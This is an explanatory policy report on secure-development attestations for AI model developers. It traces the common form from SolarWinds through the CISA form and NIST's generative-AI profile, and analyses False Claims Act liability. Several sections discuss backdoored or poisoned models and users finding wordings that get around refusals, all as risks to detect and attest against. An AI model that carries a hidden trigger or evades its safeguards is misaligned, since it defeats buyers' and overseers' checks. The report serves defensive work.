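# Secure development attestations for AI model developers

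## Software attestations and how a trained model differs from software

A secure development attestation is a signed statement by a supplier that it follows named security practices when it builds a product. The buyer usually cannot inspect the supplier's servers or read its code, so it relies on a statement from someone authorized to sign for the supplier. The US government set out to collect such statements from software companies after Russian intelligence used a routine software update to reach federal agencies in 2020. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes technical standards, extended the underlying practices to generative AI models, which produce text, code or images.

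Whether a developer could sign a useful statement about a trained model depends on how closely the model resembles the software the government designed the attestation for. Developers store and guard a model much as they do other software, but its behavior comes from a very different source.

### From SolarWinds to the common form

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's network as early as January 2019 and first put test code into Orion. From February 2020, the intruders planted malicious code in a file that SolarWinds unknowingly shipped in its own updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised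 update and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. Confirming that the update came from SolarWinds would not have helped these customers, because the intruders had tampered with it inside the company, where customers could not look, before SolarWinds shipped it.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, partly in response. The order (Federal Register, 2021) directed NIST to identify practices that make the software supply chain safer. NIST's guidance had to cover, among other things, separate build environments, automated checks for vulnerabilities, and "attesting to conformity with secure software development practices". NIST responded mainly with the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices and tasks, and finalized version 1.1 in February 2022.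 The catalogue has four parts: preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each task has a code, such as PO.5.1 for separating and protecting every environment used for development.

The executive order also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, to make the agencies comply. OMB did so in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022). It allowed agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following NIST's guidance, and "software" included cloud services and any product containing software. OMB assigned the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to draft a standard form. The two agencies released it on March 11, 2024, according to CISA's *Secure Software Development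 Attestation Form* (2024). It is called the common form because many agencies can use the same document. Its use has been optional for agencies since January 2026, when OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded M-22-18.

### What a software producer signs

The signer of the form in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* declares that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use of" certain practices in developing the software. The practices fall under four numbered claims, and an appendix links each claim to tasks in the SSDF.

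1. The producer develops and builds the software in secure environments. This is the longest claim, with six parts. The producer separates and protects each environment, logs and audits the trust relationships that control access, and enforces multi-factor authentication. It documents and keeps to a minimum any risky software products inside those environments, encrypts sensitive data such as credentials, and monitors operations so that it can respond to incidents.
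2. The producer makes "a good-faith effort" to maintain trusted source code supply chains. In practice it runs automated tools, or something comparable, to address the security of its own code and of components from outside, and it manages the vulnerabilities that turn up.
3. The producer maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible". Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what anyone has done to it since.
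4. The producer uses automated tools or comparable processes to check for security vulnerabilities, both continuously and before each release. It has a policy for dealing with what it finds before the product ships, and it runs a vulnerability disclosure program, a channel through which outsiders can report flaws.

The first claim is most relevant to the SolarWinds case, since the intruders had been inside the company's network for a year before they planted any malicious code that shipped. A company whose records have gaps could honestly sign the second and third claims, provided it had made a real effort. None of the four is a promise that the finished product is free of flaws or malicious code.

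The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company must sign the attestation, and a knowingly false statement may be a crime. One attestation can cover a single product, several products or all of the company's products. It stays in force for later versions until the company notifies the agencies that its practices have changed. It covers only code that the company developed itself. CISA estimates that each response takes three hours and twenty minutes, including the time to gather data. That is very little time for a company with many products, which suggests that CISA expected signers to summarize practices they had already documented rather than conduct a new investigation.

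Instead of signing the form, a producer can tick a box and attach an outside assessment. The assessor must be certified by FedRAMP, the federal program that clears cloud services for government use, or approved in writing by an agency official. It must also assess the producer against NIST guidance that covers every element of the form. Under M-22-18, an agency could require an outside assessment for a sufficiently critical product, but the minimum was self-attestation, which requires no examination by anyone outside the company. The executive order had also called for guidance on giving purchasers, on request, artifacts that demonstrate conformance, such as records of the tools' output. OMB let agencies ask for these artifacts "as needed", and the common form requires none.

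A supplier that cannot attest to every practice can identify the ones it cannot vouch for, document what it does instead to reduce the risk, and submit a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for closing the gaps. If the agency finds this satisfactory, it may use the software, though CISA adds that the agency must then request an extension or waiver from OMB. The documents are not made public. This is presumably a fallback for an ordinary software company, but a model developer might need it more often, because some of the four claims are hard to make in full about a trained model.

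### How developers make a model

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Those probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A large model has many billions of weights.

To build a model, a developer first collects text and code from the public web, licensed collections and other sources, then filters out junk and duplicates. There is far too much data for people to read. NIST's July 2024 profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), adapts the SSDF to AI models. It warns that developers may acquire training datasets from "unknown, untrusted sources".

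Next comes pre-training. Engineers write code that defines the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, and they give the weights random starting values. A training program then shows the model passages from the data and penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(next token | preceding text)

Here θ stands for all the weights together. Suppose the passage runs "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 a penalty of about 0.1. The program works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the penalty, and makes it:

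θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The symbol ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Practical systems average over many passages and use refinements of this rule. The program repeats the step a very large number of times. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert review, cites an estimate that the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. People choose the data, the architecture, the penalty and the step size, but the training process sets the value of each weight.

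A model fresh from pre-training is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The set might consist of conversations in which a person asks something and receives a good answer or, for some requests, a refusal. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, which are scored by a human rater, a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer (a reward model), or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training then shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the same expert review, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement after the initial training.

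Evaluation means structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, from exam questions and programming tasks to attempts to draw out harmful answers. After a bad result, the developer goes back to an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues call model development "much more of an art than an exact science", in which developers work on code, data and parameters over many iterations. So the history of a released model tends to include abandoned runs, changed data mixes and several rounds of fine-tuning.

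At release, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Often a different company builds the product that customers use. That company adds instructions, filters and connections to other software, and may fine-tune the model again. The NIST profile calls the organization that trains the model the "model producer", the one that builds on it the "system producer", and the one that buys the result the "acquirer".

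### Source code and weights

Programmers write down what an ordinary program will do in source code. A compiler translates that code into a form the machine can run, and a version-control system records who changed which line and when. Anyone with the source and the same build tools can, with some care, rebuild the program and compare the result with what the vendor shipped. Booth and colleagues point out that engineers can also version and reproduce the source code that defines a model's architecture. However, the final weights come into existence only with training and fine-tuning, and the limits on tracking arise in collecting and processing the data and in training the model.

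The source code for a login routine might take twenty lines to look up the user, scramble the submitted password with a fixed formula, compare the result with the stored value, and lock the account after five failures. A reviewer can point to the line that sets the limit of five and find out who wrote it. If a programmer changes the limit to three, the reviewer knows that accounts will lock after three failures and that the password comparison will work as before.

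A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but no file contains a rule telling it to. The developer trained it on examples of refusals and rewarded refusals in reinforcement learning, which produced weights that make a refusal the likely response to such a request. The model uses the same weights to translate French and correct spelling. A reviewer cannot tell from reading the weights which requests the model will refuse or how it will respond to a rewording that nobody has tried. Finding out requires asking the model many times and in many forms, and even a thousand refusals do not guarantee that it will refuse the next request. Users do find wordings that get the model to comply, and Booth and colleagues list queries crafted to produce undesirable output among the risks they set out to address.

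In a commercial product, the refusal may come from a separate filter that blocks the request before the model receives it. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. If the filter is a list of forbidden phrases, a reviewer can read it like any other code. If it is another trained model, the reviewer faces the same difficulty as with the main model.

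Fixing a model also differs from fixing software. A programmer who finds a fault in a login routine can edit the code and rebuild the program, often within minutes. If a model answers a request it should refuse, its developer can't correct a faulty line and must instead fine-tune the model again, which may alter behavior elsewhere, add a filter, or retrain. Booth and colleagues advise developers to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan a response to a vulnerability, and to test again after any retraining. Retraining with the same data and code doesn't normally reproduce exactly the same weights, because random starting values, the order of the data and small rounding differences between processors affect the result. Developers can control some of these factors, but doing so has drawbacks. To verify a large model by rebuilding it, an outsider would need the data,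 the full recipe and an enormous amount of computing power.

A program's source code is a complete account of its instructions, and a patient reviewer can check any part of it. No such account exists yet for a model's weights, and Booth and colleagues concede that some models are so complex that they "cannot easily be thoroughly inspected". The contrast can be overstated, however. Large programs run to millions of lines, no single person reads all of them, and serious bugs survive for years in code that anyone can inspect. Researchers have also had some success in tracing particular model behaviors to patterns inside the network.

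The four claims of the common form apply unevenly to a model. The first, which covers measures such as separated environments and multi-factor authentication, applies almost unchanged, because a training cluster is a set of computers with accounts, credentials and logs, and the weights are a file on a disk. The second and third still work for the training code and the software libraries it uses. But CISA worded them in terms of code and components, and much of what determines a model's behavior is data. The form mentions neither training data nor weights. Booth and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a blurring of the old boundary between system code and system data.

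The fourth claim fits a trained model worst. Many vulnerability scanners compare code and components with known patterns of error, and no comparable catalogue exists for weights. The SSDF's practice for code review, PW.7, concerns human-readable code. The NIST profile nevertheless recommends, under PW.7, scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors (behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is present in the input), but it does not name a method for finding a backdoor in weights. As the common form stands, a model developer could truthfully make the fourth claim after scanning only the program that loads and runs the weights.

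## Claims about process, about files and about behavior

A developer could truthfully sign the common form, as a description of its own work, after scanning only the program that loads the model. A buyer could easily take that signature to mean that the model has no backdoor. The subject of a signed statement strongly affects what evidence can support it and the signer's liability if it is untrue.

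### Eight sentences about a model

A process claim is about what the developer did or regularly does inside the company, so checking it requires access to the company's records, systems and staff. An artifact claim is about a particular file or record, such as the weights delivered to a customer or the training dataset. Anyone who has the item can in principle check the claim without knowing how the developer made the item. A behavior claim is about what the model will do, including how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

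| Sentence | Kind of claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights requires two people. | Process | One employee can copy the weights alone |
| The delivered file has this hash. | Artifact | The buyer calculates a different hash |
| We scanned the model for backdoors. | Process | No scan took place |
| The model has no backdoor. | Behavior | Someone finds a trigger that works |
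| We removed medical records from the training data. | Process | Nobody ran the removal step |
| The training data contains no medical records. | Artifact | One medical record turns up in the dataset |
| The model refused 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our test. | Process | The test log has a different count |
| The model refuses harmful requests. | Behavior | The model complies with one |

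A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight would almost certainly produce a different hash, so a match shows that the buyer has the file the developer named, but not that the file is any good. Similarly, the Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered its PDF of the False Claims Act (*False claims* in the U.S. Code) since the office released it. Even so, the editors point out in a footnote in the same PDF that the statute probably cites the wrong public law number.

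"The model has no backdoor" is a claim about behavior, although it looks like an artifact claim because any backdoor would be somewhere in the weights file. Reviewers can't reliably detect a backdoor by inspecting the weights, and testing every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token triggers alone, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

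One word can turn one kind of claim into another. "We removed medical records from the training data" is true even if the developer's filter caught only half of them. "We removed all medical records" is a claim about what remains in the dataset, and a single leftover record makes it false. Changing "refused" to "refuses" turns a count of past results into a prediction. Adding "known" weakens a claim, since "the model has no known backdoor" is true even if the developer never looked for one.

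The three kinds of claim also stay valid for different lengths of time. A two-person rule can hold through any number of releases, whereas a hash identifies one file, so the developer must issue a new hash after any retraining. Test results for one version are weak evidence about a retrained version. All four claims in the common form are process claims, so one signature can reasonably cover future versions.

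### Four grades of support

The weakest support for a claim is the signer's word. It shows that a person with authority was willing to take responsibility, but that person may be wrong. Defense contractors score their own networks against NIST security requirements on a scale from -203 to 110. According to the National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026), one Navy contractor gave itself a perfect 110, but the government scored it at -170. The contractor agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to resolve the resulting allegations. This is a single case that the government chose to pursue, so it doesn't show how far self-assessments are usually off.

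Retained records are better evidence. They include scanner output, test transcripts, and logs showing who approved each copy of the weights. Staff create most of these records as they work, and an investigator can later compare them with what the company signed. But the company still writes and keeps them, and the buyer may never see them. A draft of the common form included a warning that agencies might ask producers for further documents, such as a list of the software's components. ReversingLabs, a company that sells software security tools, points out that the final version mentions only "agency-specific instructions".

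An outside inspector can read the records, interview staff, and try to copy the weights using one person's credentials. How useful the inspection is depends on what the developer lets the inspector see and whether the inspector is independent enough to give a client bad news.

Technical proof is a check that doesn't depend on trusting the developer. In the simplest example, a buyer recalculates a hash. More elaborate versions use digital signatures or special hardware.

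These grades measure how much the buyer has to take on trust, not how much the claim matters. A claim verified by a matching hash is close to certain, but the match alone is almost no evidence of safety. An inspector's finding that two people must approve access to the weights is less certain but probably more useful.

Claims about files are the easiest to prove technically, provided the buyer has the files. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and hardly any customers receive the training data, so they may have to rely on an inspector or the developer's word. For most claims about process, inspection is the strongest check available. Outsiders can test claims about behavior as much as they like, but the results directly support only claims about the inputs they tried.

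### When a signed claim is false in law

On the common form, CISA cites the criminal statute 18 U.S.C. 1001, *Statements or entries generally*, which makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a "materially false" statement to the federal government. The usual maximum is five years in prison. An executive who makes an honest mistake about the company's practices has not committed this crime.

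The False Claims Act is a civil law with a lower bar for liability. It applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. If the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully, a court may reduce the triple damages to double. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives a company's own employees a reason to come forward. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *A New Test for Federal Contractors* warns that a knowingly false attestation could bring both criminal and civil liability.

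"Knowingly" is broader here than in everyday speech. The U.S. Code defines it to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard of whether the information is true, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A chief executive who signs a statement that access to the weights requires two people, without asking anyone whether such a rule exists, may be liable even if they sincerely believe the statement.

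The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the health program for poor and disabled people, using codes for particular counseling services. After a 17-year-old patient died, her mother and stepfather learned that few of the staff were licensed to provide those services, and they sued. The clinic's owner argued that submitting a bill says nothing about whether the clinic complied with licensing rules. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the codes described specific services and were misleading without the fact that few of the staff were licensed to provide them. It compared such half-truths to a seller's statement that mentions two roads planned near a property but not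 a third that might cut through it.

The Court then made materiality hard to prove. The government can't make a requirement material just by labeling it a condition of payment, and it isn't enough that the government could have refused to pay. According to Mann's *Opinion analysis*, the falsehood must be serious enough that the government would in fact have withheld payment. A contractor that sells guns should know they have to shoot, even if the contract doesn't say so. But the Court did not think a health contractor committed fraud merely by failing to disclose that it used foreign-made staplers when its contract required American ones. If an agency pays in full when it actually knows about a violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the clinic's owner was liable.

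An agency that accepts a supplier's list of missing practices and keeps paying will struggle to argue later that those practices were material. Agencies can also now choose whether to collect the form, so a supplier accused of a false attestation could point to agencies that buy similar products without one.

### Illumina and ILC Dover

Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over machines it sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the machines' software had vulnerabilities and the company had no adequate program for finding and fixing them. The government also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed the software met cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought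 the lawsuit and received $1.9 million. No court determined that Illumina was liable. The company denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

Many cybersecurity settlements concern how a contractor protects its own network. The Illumina allegations were about how a company designed, built and staffed a product's security, so the case matches the common form more closely.

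ILC Dover, an aerospace contractor, and its affiliate ILC Astrospace settled for $13 million in November 2026. *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes this as the Justice Department's largest recovery in such a case so far. The government alleged that ILC had not put in place all the security controls its contracts required, although its consultants had told it that dozens were missing. ILC's former director of security, who had raised the problem internally before suing, will receive $2.35 million. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the issues before settling.

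Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) emphasizes that the government did not allege that anyone had broken into ILC's systems. So a company can have to pay for an untrue security statement even when no known harm has followed from it. The consultants' role matters too. Miller & Chevalier suggest that attaching an outside assessment to the common form, instead of signing it, may lower a company's risk because the company can reasonably rely on the assessor. But that protects a company only if the assessment is favorable or the company acts on it. If management ignores a bad report, the report is some of the best evidence of knowledge an investigator could find.

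By Arnold & Porter's count, whistleblowers initiated 11 of the 17 settlements under the department's cyber-fraud initiative, so self-attestation has more force than one would expect from a form that nobody routinely checks. Still, a settlement is weak evidence of what a court would decide. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article, it is unclear whether cybersecurity certifications are central enough to a typical contract to satisfy the *Escobar* test.

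### The same tests applied to a model

None of these settlements was about a trained model. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists statements that could lead to such a settlement, such as those that overstate a model's accuracy, imply validation it never had, omit known limitations, or misrepresent where the training data came from.

The claim "Access to the weights requires two people" would be fairly easy to judge. It is false if one administrator could copy the file alone, and an internal email complaining about this would establish that the developer knew. Materiality is less obvious. A developer selling a general-purpose chatbot might argue that theft of the weights would hurt only the developer, since the agency would receive the same service and would have paid anyway. The government's best answer is probably that someone who can copy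 the weights unnoticed may also be able to change them.

"We scanned the model for backdoors" could be literally true but misleading if the developer left out that the scan found something suspicious. The sentence would then resemble the seller's half-truth about the two roads. The same goes for a developer that lists the tests its model passed and omits the one it failed. Under *Escobar*, the omission would have to conceal a breach of a material requirement, so the government would have a weaker case if the contract didn't require testing.

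"The model has no backdoor" is the most reassuring of the eight sentences and the hardest to justify signing. If a backdoor were found, the statement would be false, though the signer probably would not have known. The government could still argue that signing it without a reliable way to check was reckless.

The claim that "the model refuses harmful requests" is almost certainly false if it means the model refuses them every time. A court might read it as a statement about what usually happens, or treat a few failures as too minor to matter. Agencies also buy models knowing that people can get around the refusals, which is evidence against materiality. The developer's position would be much worse if its own tests had shown the model refusing only 60% of them.

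### The dispute over qualifying words

The common form limits its claims to the signer's knowledge, to "a good-faith effort" and to what is "feasible". CISA also qualified the promise to encrypt sensitive data, which applies only "to the extent practicable and based on risk". Charlie Jones of ReversingLabs calls such phrases "wiggle words" and expects producers to interpret them in their own favor. Producers can also cite them when an agency complains, and regulators or courts may take a long time to settle what they require. The objection is a good one, though ReversingLabs has products to sell here. The form doesn't define how much provenance is feasible, so two companies with very different records could both sign.

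An honest company could not sign a form that demanded complete provenance for every component. Commercial software usually includes open-source components written by strangers, and its producer can't know the full history of each one. Careful companies would refuse to sign such a form, and careless ones would sign anyway, arguably with reckless disregard for the truth. The government would then have signatures from the suppliers it should trust least. Security Magazine's *The CISA releases a secure software development attestation form* argues that the criminal penalty should make a producer think twice before answering "Yes" to everything, but the penalty only helps if a producer can honestly answer "Yes".

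A knowledge qualifier also protects the signer less than it seems to. The Ninth Circuit's *USA, et al v. United Healthcare Insurance Co, et al* (2016) concerned private Medicare insurers, which must certify that their billing data is accurate "based on best knowledge, information, and belief". A whistleblower alleged that the insurers had designed their reviews of medical records to miss diagnosis codes that shouldn't have been there. In the passage that Horvitz & Levy quote, the court held that insurers that deliberately design reviews this way can no longer make the certification. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, and nobody had yet proved the allegations. A district judge dismissed the government's own complaint in October 2017, partly because it was too vague, according to Crowell & Moring's *Advantage United Healthcare* (2017). Even so, the court's reasoning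 extends easily to a developer that chooses a backdoor scan because the scan never finds anything.

The reply works for things a company can't fully control, such as the history of other people's code, but less well for things it can. A company decides whether to encrypt its passwords, so it's hard to see why a promise to encrypt them needs the qualifier "to the extent practicable". A model developer could likewise state its two-person rule without a qualifier.

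An attestation about the origin of web-scale training data has to allow for some gaps, but the developer could list which datasets have a recorded source and which don't. An honest company can sign such a list, and an investigator can disprove it if it is false. Qualifiers weaken claims about behavior the most. A developer with no means of finding a backdoor can truthfully say, "To the best of my knowledge, the model has no backdoor," so a buyer would learn more from a sentence that gives the file's hash, the scan the developer ran on it and the result.

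## What the NIST generative AI profile asks of model developers

NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, is probably the closest thing the US government has to a list of practices that a model developer could sign, though Booth and colleagues wrote it as voluntary guidance, not as an attestation. Some of its recommendations would make good attestations almost unchanged, but others would leave both the signer and the buyer unsure what the signer had promised.

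### Practices, tasks and items

The profile is a long table that supplements the SSDF, and NIST warns against using it alone. NIST divides each practice into tasks and suggests a priority for each task. A "high" task is critically important to the security of model development compared with the others, a "medium" task directly supports that security, and a "low" task is useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are high, 22 medium and 5 low, though organizations can set their own priorities.

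Most tasks have AI-specific items, each marked with a letter. An R is a recommendation (something the organization should do), a C is a consideration (something it should consider doing), and an N is a note that gives information. For example, PS.2.1.R1 is the first recommendation under task PS.2.1. There are about 60 recommendations, 16 considerations and 11 notes. Ten tasks have no AI-specific items, so for those a model developer follows the SSDF.

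The profile's considerations are poorly suited to attestation. PS.1.1.C1, for example, suggests that developers consider preventing all human access to model weights, and a company could truthfully attest that it had considered this after briefly discussing the idea and rejecting it. Recommendations are more promising, but most of them set a goal without giving a method. NIST has thought about adding implementation examples, which are one-sentence suggestions for carrying out a task, to a future version.

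The profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. Booth and colleagues leave out deployment and operation. They include the cybersecurity of training data but exclude most other data governance. An attestation based on the profile could therefore address tampering with a dataset, but not whether the developer had permission to use it or how a provider maintains its filters after release. The boundary is not entirely clear, because RV.1.1.R1 recommends logging and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which for a released model looks a lot like operation.

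### Additions for data and weights

The SSDF is mainly about code. Booth and colleagues add one practice and six tasks, mostly to cover the data used to develop a model and the resulting weights.

The new practice, PW.3, is to confirm the integrity of data before using it. It applies to data for training, testing, fine-tuning and "aligning", which means teaching the model how to behave, for instance when to refuse. It has three tasks:

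- PW.3.1 (high priority) is to analyze the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and to reduce the risks as necessary. Suggested methods include filtering, fact-checking and anomaly detection, which looks for records unlike the rest. Whether any of these would catch a careful poisoner is a separate question.
- PW.3.2 (medium) is to track the provenance of all this data when the developer knows it, and to document which data has no known provenance.
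- PW.3.3 (medium) is to include adversarial samples, inputs that someone has crafted to make a model fail, in the training and testing data. The aim is a model that resists such attacks better.

Two more high-priority tasks are to protect the data (PS.1.2) and the weights and configuration settings (PS.1.3) from unauthorized access and modification. Developers should monitor the data's integrity continuously and consider keeping the data after training, in case an investigator later needs it to find the root cause of a fault. They should keep the weights and settings apart from the training data and give each person or program only the access it needs. They should also choose further measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, computers with no network connection, or a rule that several people must authorize access.

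The sixth task, PO.5.3, is to monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity. Booth and colleagues want the monitoring tools to raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. A developer might set an alert for when somebody starts copying a weights file out of the training cluster.

The profile also adds AI-specific items to many existing SSDF tasks. Under PS.1.1, developers should store reward models separately from the main models and the data, presumably because anyone who could alter a reward model could change the behavior that training reinforces. Under PS.3.2, they should track which models they trained on sensitive data, such as payment card details, and decide whether to restrict those models to people who already have access to that data. PW.6.1.C1 suggests safer ways to save a model, since some file formats can carry malicious code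 that runs when someone loads the file.

### From the common form to the profile

CISA released the common form four months before NIST finished the profile, so none of the six new tasks appears in it. The appendix to CISA's form links the four claims to 31 of the 42 tasks in the SSDF. The second column of the table below comes from that appendix. The last column is an unofficial suggestion of which new tasks would extend each claim to a model.

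| Claim in the common form | SSDF tasks that CISA cites | Examples of what the profile adds to those tasks | New tasks that would extend the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure environments | PO.3.2, PO.3.3, PO.5.1, PO.5.2 | Limit access to training pipelines; monitor changes to stored models | PO.5.3, PS.1.2, PS.1.3 |
| 2. Trusted source code supply chains | 13 tasks, including PS.1.1 (secure storage of code) and PS.2.1 (ways to verify a release) | Store weights as securely as code; provide hashes or signatures for models | PW.3.1 |
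| 3. Provenance | 10 tasks, including PS.3.2 (provenance records) and PW.4.4 (checks on acquired components) | Track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives | PW.3.2 |
| 4. Checks for vulnerabilities | 19 tasks, including PW.7.2 (code review), PW.8.2 (testing) and RV.1.3 (vulnerability disclosure) | Scan models for backdoors; test again after retraining | PW.3.1, PW.3.3 |

The form does not cover weights, even though CISA cites PS.1.1 under the second and fourth claims and Booth and colleagues list weights among what PS.1.1 should protect. CISA offers the mapping only "for reference purposes". The wording of the four claims is what binds the signer, and a note just before the company's details limits those claims to "code developed by the producer".

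The training program is clearly code that the producer developed. Most of the training data is not code, and other people wrote it. The weights are harder to classify. A training program generates weights from data somewhat as a compiler generates an executable from source code, and Booth and colleagues recommend that "secure code storage" include them. But they also broadened the title of practice PS.1 from code to "code and data" and wrote a separate task for weights, which they would hardly have needed to do if "code" already covered them. The narrower reading, which excludes weights, seems more natural, and a developer accused of a false statement would certainly prefer it.

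A company that builds on someone else's model can leave even more out. The form excludes third-party components, as well as software that is freely obtained and publicly available. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and sells the result to an agency as a chatbot. It could sign for its fine-tuning script and its user interface, and the signature might cover almost nothing that determines the chatbot's answers. The second claim would still oblige it to make a good-faith effort to address the security of third-party components, but the form doesn't explain what that means for a model. (PW.4.4 in the profile does address acquired models.)

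CISA could fix the scope by changing the note to "code, model weights and datasets that the producer developed, trained or assembled". This change would not be enough on its own, because the second and fourth claims would still assume ordinary code.

### Which items a developer could sign

A reasonable test for an attestation is whether two competent people with the same records would agree on whether it is true. Ten of the profile's AI-specific tasks and recommendations vary widely in how well they meet that test.

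| Item | What the developer should do | Could a developer sign it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| PS.2.1.R1 | Provide hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components | Yes |
| PS.1.3.R1 | Keep weights separate from training data | Yes |
| PW.3.2 | Track known provenance and document which data has none | Yes, if the records cover every dataset |
| PW.8.2.R2 | Test a model again after retraining it or adding data sources | Yes, though one trivial test would be enough |
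| PS.3.1.R3 | Keep documentation of the entire training process | Risky, because one unrecorded run could make it false |
| PS.1.3.R4 | Add risk-proportionate protections for weights | Only after naming the protections |
| RV.2.2.R2 | Set criteria for withdrawing a model or going back to an earlier version | Yes, but the buyer learns little without the criteria |
| RV.1.1.R1 | Log, monitor and analyze all inputs and outputs | Not if customers run the model on their own computers |
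| PW.3.1 | Analyze data for signs of poisoning and other problems | Only after naming the methods and the data they covered |
| PW.7.2.R1 | Scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and other security issues | Only after naming the models, the scans and their limits |

PS.2.1.R1 is the easiest item to check. A buyer can see whether the developer provided a hash for each file and whether those hashes match the ones the buyer computes. The item needs almost no interpretation beyond deciding which files count as components. Matching hashes are weak evidence of safety, since SolarWinds could have supplied a correct hash for its compromised update.

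PW.7.2.R1 calls for scanning "all AI models", which could mean every model that the developer releases, or also the abandoned runs and intermediate versions that it keeps on its servers. A scanner can search a model file for malware that would run on loading, but there is no agreed procedure for finding backdoors in the weights. The recommendation also calls for scanning "in accordance with the organization's code review and analysis policies", so each company sets its own standard. A developer whose policy requires only a malware scan could claim compliance in the same words as one that spent months probing its model for hidden triggers.

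NIST rates the task that includes backdoor scans as high priority and the one that includes hashes as medium. This makes sense as advice, since a backdoor could do far more harm than a missing hash. But if an agency built a form from the high-priority tasks alone, the form would include the promise about backdoor scans, which is vague, and leave out the one about hashes, which can be checked.

Several of the other items need only specific details. "We apply risk-proportionate protections to the weights" is hard to disprove, whereas an inspector can test "We encrypt the stored weights and require two people to approve any export." RV.1.1.R1 has a different problem. A developer that publishes its weights can't see what users type into their own copies, so it could not honestly attest to following the recommendation for those copies. A form that required this item from everyone would exclude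 open-weight developers for a reason unrelated to the quality of their work.

### The profile as a basis for attestation

The profile seems a reasonable starting point. It uses the same task codes as the common form, so an agency could extend the form without inventing a new system. Booth and colleagues also address attestation, suggesting that a buyer and its suppliers agree on who is responsible for each task and how each party "will attest to its conformance". Under PO.3.3, they give attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets as examples of evidence that a developer's tools might generate.

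Another argument is that much of the advice has a track record. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, welcoming the decision to adapt proven security practices instead of "reinventing the wheel". This is a good argument for access controls and monitoring, which work much the same way whatever the file contains, but a weaker one for analyzing web-scale data for poison or scanning weights for backdoors, because ordinary software security offers much less relevant experience.

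Booth and colleagues caution that the profile is "not a checklist to follow". They expect each organization to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and to change or omit items as needed. The statement "We follow SP 800-218A" therefore means very little, because two developers could both make it after choosing quite different items. But NIST gives the same caution about the SSDF, and CISA still based a form on it by choosing a minimum set of practices and wording them as four claims. Someone would have to make a similar choice for models. The caution is not much reason to avoid attestation, though it is a good reason not to attach the whole table to a contract.

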